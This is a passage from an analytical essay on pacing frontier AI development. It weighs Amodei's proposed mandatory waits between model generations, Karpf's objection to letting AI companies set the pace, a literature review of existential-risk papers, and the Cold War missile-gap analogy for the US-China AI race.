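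Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation in November. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because people's choices change the odds. This is an argument against treating a probability of extinction as fixed.

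The proposed wait would matter more as AI research speeds up. If four generations of models take six months each, three waits of three months would extend the total from 24 months to 33, or by 38%. If each generation takes only three months, the same waits would extend the total from 12 months to 21, or by 75%. The wait would therefore have the most effect in the situation that the forecasters fear. It would have less effect if companies used the time to prepare the next model in other ways.

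Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse but objected to letting AI companies set the pace. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public, so a slowdown on its terms might protect its position. This is a good reason for a legislature to write the rules but a weak reason to reject the warning, which might be correct even if Anthropic would profit from it.

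If a slowdown works, the forecasts that prompted it will look wrong, because AI research will have taken longer to automate than predicted. Some people will then say that the danger was exaggerated. To judge the warning fairly, they would have to estimate what would have happened without it.

### What accounts of AI catastrophe leave out

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for the unstated assumptions in academic work on existential risk from AI. They searched two large databases in September 2024 and found 233 records. After removing duplicates and unsuitable records, they reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers.

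Almost none of the 81 papers discussed the conditions that AI development depends on, such as chips, investment, data centres and politics. Most treated AI as an independent agent whose abilities would keep growing. American intelligence analysts had made a similar mistake when they assumed the Soviet Union could build missiles as fast as its factories allowed, without also having to pay for civilian needs such as housing.

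Bareis and colleagues also argue that numbers in these papers work as calls to action. If a researcher writes that some measure would reduce the risk of catastrophe by a certain amount, readers will feel that somebody ought to take it, even if the figure is a guess. They add that a precise number makes its author seem like an expert on the future, much as Sackman said of Delphi. Stories in which AGI arrives suddenly have a similar effect, because they suggest there is very little time to act.

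These are useful criticisms, but Bareis and colleagues go too far in concluding that the risks are "wishful worries" rather than plausible futures. A paper can leave out chips and politics and still be right about the danger, just as an analyst can be right that a country has missiles but wrong about how many. A call to action is not a fault in itself either, since doctors who estimate the risks of smoking also hope people will stop.

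Their sample also misses much of the debate, because the search predated *Superintelligence Strategy* and *AI 2027* and excluded the reports and websites where much work on AI risk is published. Both works focus closely on chips and rivalry with China. Bareis and colleagues complained that geopolitics was missing, while Huang complained that *AI 2027* had made it too neat. Adding politics to a forecast does not help much if the forecast only includes two countries and treats each as a single actor.

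### When the rivalry is real

People who describe AI as a race can reply that they observed the competition themselves rather than inheriting the idea from the Cold War. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, both governments want to lead in AI, and the employees who signed the July letter described the competitive pressure from experience. A government that dismissed this evidence as an old habit of thought could make a serious mistake.

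The missile gap supports part of this reply. The Soviet Union was a real rival and was threatening West Berlin at the time, but the Americans were wrong about how many missiles it had and what it was trying to do. A government can likewise be right that China wants to lead in AI but wrong about how close it is. Kokotajlo and his colleagues, for example, found no sign of the national AI effort they had expected in China by 2026. An analyst from 1957 might correctly answer that the absence of evidence proves nothing, but that reasoning would justify a forecast of almost any size.

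The two-power comparison also leaves out competition within the United States. Karpf describes a handful of technology companies racing for customers and investors. Congress could slow all the American ones with a single law, whereas no single government could have limited both American and Soviet missiles. The usual objection is that China would catch up, which depends on the size of the American lead. A nine-month lead would leave time for three of Amodei's 90-day waits, while a two-month lead would be shorter than one.

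The size of the gap therefore matters as much as it did in 1960, and people who want to race have the same reason to make it look small. Satellites eventually settled the argument about Soviet missiles. The evaluators that Amodei proposes could provide comparable evidence about American companies, but an American law could not get them into Chinese companies.
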